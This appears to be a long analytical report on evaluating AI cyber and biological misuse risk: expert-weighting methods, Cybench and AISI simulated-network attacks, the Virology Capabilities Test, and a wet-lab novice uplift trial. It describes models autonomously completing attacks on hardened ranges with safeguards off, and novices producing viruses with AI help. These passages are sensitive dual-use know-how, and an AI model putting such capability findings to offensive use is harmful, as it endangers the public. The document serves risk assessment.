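Roger Cooke's 1991 book sets out a method for deciding how much weight to give each expert's estimates. The organiser adds questions from the experts' field whose answers the organiser knows, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The method scores each expert on how well the true values fit the expert's probabilities and on how narrow the ranges are. The product of the two scores determines the expert's weight, but anyone whose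 first score is below a set minimum gets a weight of zero.

With 20 questions, for example, about two true values should fall outside an expert's ranges. If ten do, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, and narrow ranges can't make up for that. A well-calibrated expert would do that badly less than once in 100,000 times.

Overconfidence is common. In 33 professional studies since 2006, 227 of 320 experts failed the usual 5% test of statistical accuracy, but 25 of the studies had at least one expert who passed. Weighting experts by performance gave better results than weighting them equally in most of these studies, and it also did better on questions not used to set the weights. Almost all of this evidence comes from people who practise the method, but it still makes a good case for testing experts, especially as performance on general-knowledge questions did not predict performance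 in an expert's own field.

The estimate for the hardest puzzle in the pilot would fall from 58% to about 46% if Group B had three-quarters of the weight, and rise to about 63% if Group A did. The groups' past accuracy would be a better basis for choosing the weights than the number of people left in each group.

Suitable questions are hard to find. Experts could predict the results of an uplift study before its publication, or how far a new model will get in a simulated attack, but someone who is good at this might still misjudge criminals. The same problem limits a test that Lorenz and Fritz ran on their simulated experts. They hid one AI agent's score on a security benchmark and asked these experts to predict it from the other agents' scores. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by only about 4.5 to 6 points on average, but their accuracy at predicting benchmark scores is weak evidence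 that they can predict harm.

### Simulated networks in December 2026

Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% of Cybench in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% to 60% later that year. The best models can now probably solve nearly all of it, so evaluators have moved on to harder tests.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated computer networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. This addresses part of Group B's objection, because the model has to deal with many connected problems. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack on a small, weakly defended network called The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

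AISI then spent five months on Zero Energy, a much better defended network with no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed. On 1 December, AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

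Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main caveats. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security staff were watching the network or responding. A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The network was small and had no real users. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

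AISI's failed prediction shows that even the people who build these tests can underestimate how fast models improve. The SaferAI experts only had to predict what would follow if a model solved the hardest puzzles, not when one would solve them. The new results show that models have probably reached that level, but they don't show how often criminals with such a model succeed.

They weaken one of Group B's arguments, at least for the newest models, which can clearly handle connected problems as well as isolated ones. But Group B was judging a model that could solve nothing harder than a particular puzzle, and the Astra models are far more capable. Group B's other argument, that few criminals can use a model well, remains untested because AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

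Records of real attacks can't show which of the pilot's answers is right either. techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* summarises the NCSC's 2026 review, which found that none of the AI use it saw in real attacks had enabled a new class of attack. This finding is consistent with any of the pilot's answers, since the pilot was about attackers succeeding more often at a familiar kind of attack. Calculating a success rate also requires counting failed attacks, which victims may never notice and criminals don't publish. Jackson and colleagues note that as more attackers use AI, it becomes harder to find attacks without AI for comparison.

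An uplift study would be a better test. Researchers could recruit people with modest skills, give some of them a model, and have everyone attack a simulated network with active defenders. They would need to repeat this with models of different strengths to see whether the probability of success rises with Cybench performance, as the experts expected. Jackson and colleagues suggest using such trials to check individual parts of a risk model. Researchers have compared experts' forecasts with the outcome of a biology trial, but neither SaferAI study includes a comparison of this kind.

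## The Virology Capabilities Test and what its questions leave out

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, and the Center for AI Safety released the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in April 2025. They asked virologists to write questions based on their own laboratory experience. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Cybench's puzzles, by contrast, came from hacking competitions, so experts had to work out afterwards how the puzzles related to real attacks.

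### How 500 questions became 322

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that the test's contributors needed at least a year of graduate-level research experience and had almost six years on average. Their questions had to test knowledge that matters for competent laboratory work, including the tacit knowledge that researchers pick up in lab meetings and hallway conversations.

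The 68 contributors submitted more than 500 questions. Other experts reviewed and edited each one, and neither side knew who the other was. The team also removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

The search rule is a better check of a question's difficulty than a panel's opinion, because a layperson who finds the answer online proves that the question isn't hard. But a web search can probably fix many of a beginner's mistakes, and the rule removes questions about those. The test is therefore better suited to showing what a model might offer beyond the internet than how much it would help with ordinary problems.

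VCT covers methods that are useful for medicine but could also be misused. It leaves out general molecular biology and a small amount of virology that the team considered too hazardous. SecureBio stresses that the test does not measure danger as such, since researchers use all of these methods every day for beneficial work.

### Virologists against models

Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test, while OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8%. The experts' score is better than it looks. Ho and Berg (2025) explain in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that test-takers had to select every correct statement in a list and none of the incorrect ones. If a question has five statements, someone who judges each one correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others, will get the whole question right only 22%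 of the time (0.74^5). With 85% accuracy on each statement, the score would be 44%.

The experts said which methods they knew best and answered only questions about those. On the same questions, o3 outscored 94% of the experts. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives the number of experts as three dozen, so only about two did better than o3. This comparison is fairer than comparing o3's 43.8% with the experts' 22.1%, because the 43.8% covers the whole test. It also counters the objection that models win only because no single virologist knows the entire field.

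The correct answers are the ones a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio concludes that individual experts are worse than it had expected at identifying the consensus, and that models are good at it because they have learned from the writings of many specialists. According to the Hindustan Times, the latest models score about as well as teams of top virologists, which fits this explanation. SecureBio also found a few questions where models consistently disagreed with the official answer. Some of the official answers may be wrong, but that would lower the models' scores as well as the experts', so it doesn't easily explain the models' lead.

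### From a written fault to help at the bench

The SecureBio virologist who wrote the account recalls showing colleagues pictures of cells and pages of a lab notebook during a PhD, and asking what to try next. VCT's questions resemble those conversations, which is the main reason to think that scores bear on real laboratory help. Different features of the questions support different parts of that claim:

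| Feature of the questions | What a high score supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| They describe a problem and ask for its cause or the next step | The model can diagnose a problem that someone has described well | Whether a beginner would notice the problem and describe it |
| Two-thirds include an image | The model can interpret visual results | Whether a beginner would know what to photograph |
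| Web searches did not give non-experts the answer | The model offers something that the internet does not readily provide | How often beginners get stuck on problems this hard |
| Virologists drew them from experience | The problems occur in practice | Whether the mix of problems matches a real project |
| They ask for a judgment, not an action | The model can give correct advice | Whether a beginner could carry it out |

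SecureBio partly accepts that asking such detailed questions already takes expertise. It replies that manuals, tutorials and the models themselves can get a beginner far enough to get stuck, and that VCT covers the problems people are then most likely to fail on without an experienced guide. This is plausible, but the questions can't support it because none of them tests whether a beginner would get that far.

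In a study by Scale AI's research division, novices took the test with the help of language models and averaged 28%, the Hindustan Times reports. That is higher than the virologists' score but far below the 55% to 61% that the latest models score alone. The novices may have used weaker models, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A similar gap appeared in the Oxford study, in which people using chatbots did much worse than the chatbots alone. The novices had an advantage over beginners in a laboratory, because an expert had already described the problem for them.

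### Why Epoch AI preferred it to LAB-Bench and WMDP

In a June 2025 review for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg examined the biological risk tests of eight AI developers. The most common public benchmarks were VCT, parts of LAB-Bench, and WMDP. FutureHouse's LAB-Bench has multiple-choice questions on research skills such as reading figures and understanding protocols (the written procedures for experiments). WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) tests weapons-related knowledge and has 1,273 questions on biology.

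Ho and Berg judged VCT substantially more informative than LAB-Bench and WMDP because of the questions in each. One part of LAB-Bench takes published protocols, inserts errors and asks the model to find them. These errors may not be the kind that people make, and anyone who wanted to follow the protocol could read the correct version. WMDP's questions reminded them of a science quiz. Its developers wanted to help researchers make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, so they had less need to imitate practical work. VCT targets unwritten know-how relevant to working with animal viruses.

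Neither Ho nor Berg is presented as a virologist, and they thank Jasper Götting, the VCT paper's first author, for feedback. But readers can check Ho and Berg's objection to the inserted errors against how FutureHouse made the questions, without relying on anyone's authority. People outside the field will find it harder to judge whether VCT's problems are typical of real laboratories.

Ho and Berg found that the developers' tests barely address two obstacles, hands-on skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory. Virologists describe such access as expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. People who worry more about the risk reply that many people already have it. Ho and Berg concluded that the tests do not provide strong evidence that models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but do make it too plausible to rule out.

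### The dispute over hands-on skill

Some tacit knowledge is easy to put into words when someone asks for it, such as a precaution that everyone in a laboratory takes but no protocol mentions. Other tacit knowledge, which Ho and Berg call somatic, consists of manual and visual skills gained through practice. VCT can test whether a model knows about the precaution, but not whether a beginner who has read the model's advice has the skill to follow it.

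Several specialists think the need for practical experience is a serious barrier. In Righetti's essay, published on Planned Obsolescence, the molecular biologist Erika DeBenedictis compares trying a new protocol to making meringues from someone else's recipe. The first batch probably won't be perfect, because the cook's kitchen differs a little from the recipe writer's. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, told the Hindustan Times that producing a virus is not as simple as the basic recipe suggests.

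Others are less sure that tacit knowledge is a major barrier. The experts Anthropic surveyed generally agreed that it matters, but some thought people exaggerate it. Ho and Berg observe that virologists who discuss the risks of synthetic viruses mention hands-on skill but don't treat it as much more important than other obstacles.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) also describes a 2024 experiment in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures. Those with Claude did no better than those with only the internet, but everyone did surprisingly well. Anthropic takes this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of a bottleneck than many people think. It is little more than a hint, because the experiment had only eight participants and tested easy procedures, while the dispute is about hard ones.

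The two sides may also have different beginners in mind, such as a biology graduate who has had some practice with laboratory equipment and someone who has never held a pipette and has to learn everything. DeBenedictis's comparison can support either side. If early attempts fail because each laboratory is slightly different, a model good at diagnosing failures could save a beginner many attempts, as long as the beginner can see what went wrong.

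A job analysis could narrow the disagreement. People who train new laboratory staff could say how long each task takes to learn and whether advice shortens that time. SecureBio has taken a step in this direction with two newer tests. Expert panels identified, for one test, the methods essential to any molecular biology laboratory and, for the other, the pathogens of greatest concern.

### SecureBio's ranking of evidence

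Critics often ask why anyone builds benchmarks that don't measure the real obstacles to making a weapon. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* (2026) answers by ranking the kinds of evidence. It puts theoretical arguments at the bottom, then benchmarks and other computer-based tests of models, then uplift studies in real laboratories. Nobody wants to wait for actual attacks or near misses, which would be the most conclusive evidence.

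The argument for benchmarks is largely about cost. A benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and much less to run on each new model, while a large uplift study costs millions. SecureBio compares benchmarks to the laboratory experiments that drug developers run before clinical trials. It also points out that a badly designed uplift study can miss a real effect, and readers may then conclude that there is no risk when the study couldn't detect it.

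This is a good argument for having benchmarks, but the ranking is too simple. SecureBio puts expert interviews in the theoretical tier, below benchmarks. Yet a VCT score is evidence that a model can help with laboratory work only if someone's reasoning about the questions is right, so that reasoning limits how strong the evidence can be. SecureBio partly recognises this. It considers a realistic design task more convincing than a multiple-choice test of college virology, although both are in the same tier, and admits that the link between scores and potential harm is "poorly understood".

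SecureBio's most useful proposal is to look for "correlates of uplift". Researchers would search the chat records from a laboratory study for places where a model failed to help someone avoid a common mistake. They would then check whether a benchmark question on the same method catches the same failure, and whether newer models answer it correctly. If differences in scores matched differences in how much models helped people, VCT would have the criterion evidence it now lacks. So far, SecureBio considers only one laboratory trial large enough to count, and that trial found no significant benefit for novices.

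### The decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had to decide before any large trial existed. Its policy required stronger protections for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. As Anthropic explained, the requirement also applied if the company had not yet established that a model was far enough below that threshold, so it did not need to show that the model was dangerous.

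In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with these protections, known as AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes software that monitors conversations and blocks a narrow range of harmful content, along with tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 needed them, but several results, which the model's system card reports, kept it from ruling that out:

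| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | The experts' average of 22.1% | Above it |
| Written planning trial | Risk acceptable up to 2.8 times the control group's score, significantly higher from 5 times | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules the capability out, above 80% indicates it | 83% and 72% |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | As good as experts on more than 80% | Better than experts on 17 |
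| Conversations with biosecurity specialists | None | More risk in some areas, but critical errors |

VCT scores can't explain why Anthropic treated Opus 4 differently from its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Sonnet 3.7 had also scored above the experts, and Anthropic had released it with only the standard protections. The two models differed more in the other results. In the planning trial, for example, Sonnet 3.7 had raised scores by a factor of only 1.53.

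None of this evidence was strong. The factor of 2.53 was within Anthropic's acceptable range, but with only eight to ten people per group, the true figure could easily have been above 2.8. The higher threshold, five times the control group's score, is also hard to interpret. The control group averaged 25%, and Ho and Berg point out that five times that is 125%. Anthropic did not say whether a score could exceed 100%.

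Weak evidence can still justify a precaution if the possible harm is great enough. Suppose that leaving a dangerous model unprotected would be 1,000 times as bad as adding unnecessary protections. Effective protections would then be worth adding if the chance that the model is dangerous were above 0.1%. Ho and Berg thought Anthropic's decision largely justified for a similar reason. The same evidence would be a much weaker reason to stop developing models altogether, because that would mean giving up far more.

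### VCT in late 2026

SecureBio still runs VCT on new models before their release. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% and outperformed every expert who had taken the test. GPT-5.6 Sol reached about 54%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives about 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra, both on VCT and on a revised version that is harder to answer using shortcuts. The matching scores suggest that those shortcuts contributed little to this model's result. Both scores exclude questions the model refused to answer, so they measure what it knows rather than how much help the public can get from it.

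Anthropic declared VCT saturated in 2025 because its models had passed the experts. Ho and Berg thought this was a mistake, since the best score was only 43.8%. Later scores show there was room to improve, but a threshold of 22.1%, the experts' score, no longer distinguishes between leading models. VCT is now more useful for tracking progress than for deciding whether a model might help a novice.

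MCNAIR notes that Anthropic, without waiting for proof, already treats several Claude models as able to help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. The company now concentrates on whether models can replace or greatly speed up expert researchers. To test Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had teams of experts work with the model and had other specialists grade the teams' reports. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model had not crossed the next threshold, but asked what result would have shown that it had.

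OpenAI has also added harder tests, including one in which the model carries out simulated laboratory work with harmless organisms (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many existing benchmark tasks are no longer informative, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks "theorized to be relevant" to real risks. That wording suggests that the harder tests still depend on someone's judgment that they are relevant.

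### When outside experts cannot read the questions

The more closely a biology test matches a real threat, the stronger the reason to keep its questions secret. Secrecy also keeps the answers out of models' training data. SecureBio acknowledges that it also prevents outside experts from examining the questions. A virologist who suspects that a secret test neglects an important part of the work cannot check. People found many of the faults in SWE-bench Verified because they could go back to its tasks after the first screening.

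Anthropic withholds some of its thresholds and results but shares its full assessment with outside partners. That helps, although some of those partners also produce the evidence. The consulting firm Deloitte wrote the 33 questions on biological weapons, graded the planning trial, helped develop the long virology tasks and supplied the specialists who questioned the model. Its staff may have done this work well, but a reviewer who had no part in it would be more likely to notice if the tests all missed the same thing.

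Ho and Berg argue that some of the missing information, such as the range of possible scores in the planning trial, could be published without helping anyone build a weapon. They also note that companies may have an incentive to test or report too little, and suggest that third-party tests deserve more trust.

If questions must stay secret, a developer could let independent virologists review them under secure conditions and publish a summary. The summary could list how many questions cover each broadly described task, which important tasks have no questions, and how often the reviewers disagreed with the official answers. The developer could also plant a few decoys among the questions. Readers would still have to trust the reviewers, but they could see which parts of laboratory work the test covers.

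## The laboratory trial and the experts who tried to predict it

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) scores written advice. A laboratory trial that the non-profit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025 is the best check so far on how much such advice helps beginners. Luca Righetti, who had sketched a similar experiment in 2024, was one of its senior authors. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked virologists, biosecurity experts and skilled forecasters to predict them, so the trial also tested the experts' judgment.

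### Eight weeks in the laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied 153 participants from the Boston area, none with more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Most were undergraduates, and half were in biological subjects. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with safety classifiers switched off. They chose these models partly for their VCT scores.

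Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received a goal for each task but no protocol or technical help, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. Three of the five tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production) formed a core sequence that used low-risk materials to model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

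The table compares the results with the success rates Hong and colleagues assumed when deciding how many people to recruit. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the rates for individual tasks.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Planners' assumption (without AI, with AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% | None given |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 53%, 58% |
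| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 58.5%, 85.5% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 42%, 63% |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | None given |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 18.8%, 40.4% |

The main measure was the last row. Five people without AI completed all three core tasks, and four people with AI did.

The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it (p = 0.025). But that test was one-sided, meaning it tested only for a benefit. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.05, and the researchers did not adjust for testing four tasks separately. For all 153 participants, the one-sided p-value was 0.059.

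People with AI also got further on the tasks they did not finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and 21 of those steps were completed by a larger share of people with AI than without it. The 21 results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, so an early lead can carry through the task. A statistical model of how far each person got, which accounts for this, gives a probability of between 81% and 96% that AI helped, depending on the task.

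### Nine successes are too few

If two more people had succeeded with AI, the AI group's success rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the rate without AI. The observed rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the novices' chances of success by about three-quarters or more than doubled them.

The trial would have been large enough under its planners' assumptions, but success rates were so low that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, from a 6.6% success rate to about 12%. The results are hard to reconcile with a fivefold benefit but compatible with a moderate one.

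Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one model that allows for differences in task difficulty and participant skill. They estimate that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of at least some benefit. This is probably the best single estimate of the effect, but it deserves less confidence than a planned analysis because the researchers turned to it after low completion rates had weakened the main comparison. It also applies only to single tasks, such as cell culture, and building a virus requires success at more than one.

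### What the forecasters expected

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions from 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Each person predicted what share of each group in the trial would complete all three core tasks. The biosecurity experts' median predictions fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

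| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Second figure divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The virologists, who knew most about laboratory work, made the worst predictions, but the evidence for a real difference between the groups is weak. Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else, and the superforecasters with all the experts, on both forecasts. None of the four differences was statistically significant at the 5% level. The closest was between the virologists and everyone else on the forecast for the AI group (p = 0.065). When the researchers repeatedly resampled the data at random, the three groups kept the same order in more than 75% of the samples, which is suggestive at best.

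The ranking of individuals is somewhat more convincing. Parry and colleagues scored everyone on 12 questions about the trial, and the 15 most accurate people included ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to group, the top 15 of the 77 would include no virologists only about 1.5% of the time. But the researchers admit that the cutoff at 15 was arbitrary, and all 12 questions were about a single trial.

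Virologists may have expected too much because the beginners they know have supervisors. Someone who has watched many students learn cloning in a few weeks could easily forget how often a colleague stepped in. Superforecasters have no such experience and may have started by assuming that most people fail at hard things they try alone. Nobody has tested either explanation.

### Baseline, effect and relevance

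A forecast of 40% for novices with AI combines a guess about how novices do without it and a guess about how much it helps. The experts were clearly wrong about how novices do without AI. Five of the 76 people with only the internet succeeded, so the true rate for such novices is probably between 3% and 14%. The superforecasters' 8% is within that range, but the virologists' 30% is far above it. The trial's planners were also too optimistic, but only about cloning and virus production. Their 53% for cell culture was almost exactly right, although Hong and colleagues write that more people than anticipated succeeded at it without AI.

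It is less clear whether the experts overestimated the AI. All the median forecasts for the AI group were too high, but some of that error came from overestimating the baseline. The virologists' medians imply that AI makes success 1.3 times as likely, which is closer to the pooled estimate of 1.42 than the superforecasters' factor of two. Dividing one median by another is only a rough guide to what individuals thought. All three factors in the table of forecasts lie inside the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

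The forecasts look worse in percentage points. The superforecasters expected AI to add 8 points and the virologists expected 10, while the numbers of successes make a gain of more than about 7 points unlikely. But only 6.6% of novices succeeded without AI, so even doubling that rate would add less than 7 points. Because the experts overestimated how often novices would succeed without AI, they were bound to overestimate how many points AI would add.

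Only a third question, whether success at the trial's tasks bears on the ability to make a dangerous virus, concerns conceptual validity. Most forecasters expected success at the tasks to correlate strongly with the ability to construct an influenza virus. Their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 also rose from 0.3% to 0.7% when they considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of participants with AI and 5% of those without it succeeded. The trial could not show whether they were right, because no participant tried to make a dangerous virus.

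The virologists' poor forecasts are therefore weak evidence against expert analysis of a benchmark. A virologist could correctly judge that VCT's questions describe real faults but don't test whether a beginner can act on the answers, and still be unable to predict what percentage of Boston undergraduates would complete three tasks in eight weeks.

Learning the results only slightly changed respondents' estimates of the risk of a human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 people who answered again three months later, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That drop is small compared with the spread of answers in the first survey, where the middle half ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The 15 most accurate forecasters had started with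 a slightly lower median than the rest, 0.18%.

The second round of estimates varied much less. Parry and colleagues attribute this to the trial's results and to the respondents having seen one another's forecasts. Seeing others' forecasts would narrow the range even if everyone were moving towards the wrong number.

### Was hands-on skill the obstacle?

People who had stressed tacit knowledge could point to the trial as support. Olvera cites it in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* to argue that most steps in making a weapon are physical and all of them have to succeed. If seven steps each have a 50% chance of success, the chance that all seven succeed is less than 1%, so an unskilled person who gets help with some steps is still very likely to fail.

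The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that AI makes little difference. If AI made two of the seven steps certain to succeed, the overall chance of success would rise from 0.8% to 3.1%. Most people would still fail, but four times as many would succeed. A low success rate in both groups shows that the work is hard for novices, but not which part stopped them or whether AI could help with it.

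The results for individual tasks don't fit the tacit-knowledge explanation well. Cell culture was expected to be hard for beginners because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Yet more than half of the internet group managed it without a teacher, and it was also the task where AI helped most. The planners had expected AI to produce a gain of 27 percentage points in cloning and only 5 in cell culture. Micropipetting is among the most manual laboratory tasks. On the second day, the researchers loosened the rule for moving on to other tasks because so few people had met the micropipetting standard, but about 80% eventually completed the task.

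Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) would have expected this. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for SecureBio, they object to treating everything from pipetting to expert judgment as one barrier. They estimate that a person can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. Their evidence that the basics are easy to learn includes the 7,500 students who compete each year in iGEM, a contest in engineering biological systems. Most of those students presumably have teachers, so the micropipetting and cell culture results support the claim better than iGEM does.

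Cloning went wrong largely at the planning stage. Before any bench work, participants had to choose the right DNA fragments and a method for joining them, which they could do entirely on a computer. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the AI group's notebooks and chat records with colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. The original analysis had counted 56 people as requesting the correct materials. Since only 12 of them produced the right result, a lack of hands-on skill had looked like the main obstacle.

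But many of the 56 had requested several fragments, some of them wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made their last attempt with a plan that could have worked. The 12 successes are 41% of those 29, compared with 21% of the 56. If all 60 people who requested any materials had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished the task, twice the actual number. This estimate is optimistic because people who find a good plan are probably also better at lab work, as Rodriguez and colleagues partly acknowledge when they say the rate "could be as high as" 41%. SecureBio also develops VCT and has an interest in showing that its benchmark measures something useful. Still, the notebooks are a much better record of what people did than a list of the materials they requested.

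Hong and colleagues had already reported that the models frequently gave wrong sequences and reagents. People with AI requested their first materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to request the right ones. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has recorded oral histories of cold war weapons programmes, points out in the same article that people who need a model's help can't tell when its advice is bad.

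The experts who had stressed hands-on skill were therefore right that test scores would overstate the help novices get, but only partly right about why. Manual and visual skills mattered, but the novices also often lacked the expertise to catch a bad plan. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like.

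### Much larger gains on written tasks

Also in February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that AI helps novices a great deal. The study gave 57 people questions and computer tasks from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. This is the Scale AI study in which novices averaged 28% on VCT with AI, more than the virologists, and 5% with only the internet.

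Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate across all eight benchmarks, but that figure is an odds ratio, with a confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The VCT answers came from only ten people, who took turns working with and without AI, so the result may depend on who they were. But the interval hardly overlaps with the one from the laboratory trial, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

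The choice of questions probably explains some of it. Since VCT leaves out anything a web search can answer, people with only the internet were very likely to do badly. In the laboratory, they could solve some of their problems with a video or manual, and repeat an experiment until it worked.

One of the eight benchmarks supports this explanation. For a long virology task, both groups received the scientific paper describing the method they needed. The group with AI no longer had an advantage, averaging 53% compared with 58% for the group without it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the paper had turned a search problem into a reading problem. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so this result is less reliable than the others.

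In a laboratory, novices also have to carry out the advice they get. Even with AI, the novices taking the test got 72% of the VCT questions wrong. A wrong answer in the laboratory could set a novice back more than a missed test question, because it could lead to days of work on the wrong materials.

The two studies are therefore compatible. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, compares them and infers that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. It also lists two earlier studies of written tasks, one by OpenAI using GPT-4 and one by RAND, that found no significant benefit from the models of their time. The tasks differed, but the contrast with Zhang and colleagues suggests that a finding of no benefit can go out of date quickly.

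### Newer models, other users and more time

The most serious objection to the laboratory trial is that its models are now well over a year old. Hong and colleagues call their result a mid-2025 baseline and warn against using it to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle badly written requests much better. A repeat of the trial would therefore probably find a larger benefit.

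It might not be much larger. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a benchmark of complete cloning plans, gives GPT-6 Astra the highest score, 30.6%. Most failures came from skipping checks that experienced biologists make routinely, and few came from missing basic knowledge. Given ten attempts at each of 50 protocol tasks, the model solved 36 at least once, but a user has to recognise which attempt is right, and novices are bad at that. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) finds that models do comparatively worse when a task requires tacit knowledge or a sense of which approach an expert would prefer. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, so these scores may be slightly out of date.

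Another objection is that novices are the wrong people to study. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told the Hindustan Times that people with advanced biology degrees might gain more from AI. They can ask better questions and catch more of the errors. In Anthropic's tests, PhD-level experts with its models worked faster and wrote better protocols than those with only the internet, though every protocol contained errors that would have made it fail. But the right group to study depends on the claim being tested. VCT scores raised the worry that AI could replace an experienced guide for people who lack one, so novices are the right group for testing that claim. Novices also far outnumber trained biologists. The trial is weak evidence about trained biologists, though, and Righetti, writing for METR, agrees that it directly addresses only one kind of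 threat.

Eight weeks may also have been too short. A determined person could spend a year on the work, and participants weren't allowed to study the tasks outside their sessions. The short trial could have biased the comparison in either direction. More time might have let the AI group turn its lead on intermediate steps into finished tasks, or it might have let the internet group catch up, since part of the AI group's advantage in cell culture was speed.

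Participants may also have used the models poorly. They had four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment is an obvious thing to show a model. But people who used AI more did not do better at cell culture. The trial also made success easier than it would be for someone working alone, for example by providing free materials, a ready-made laboratory and models without safety classifiers. Righetti concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

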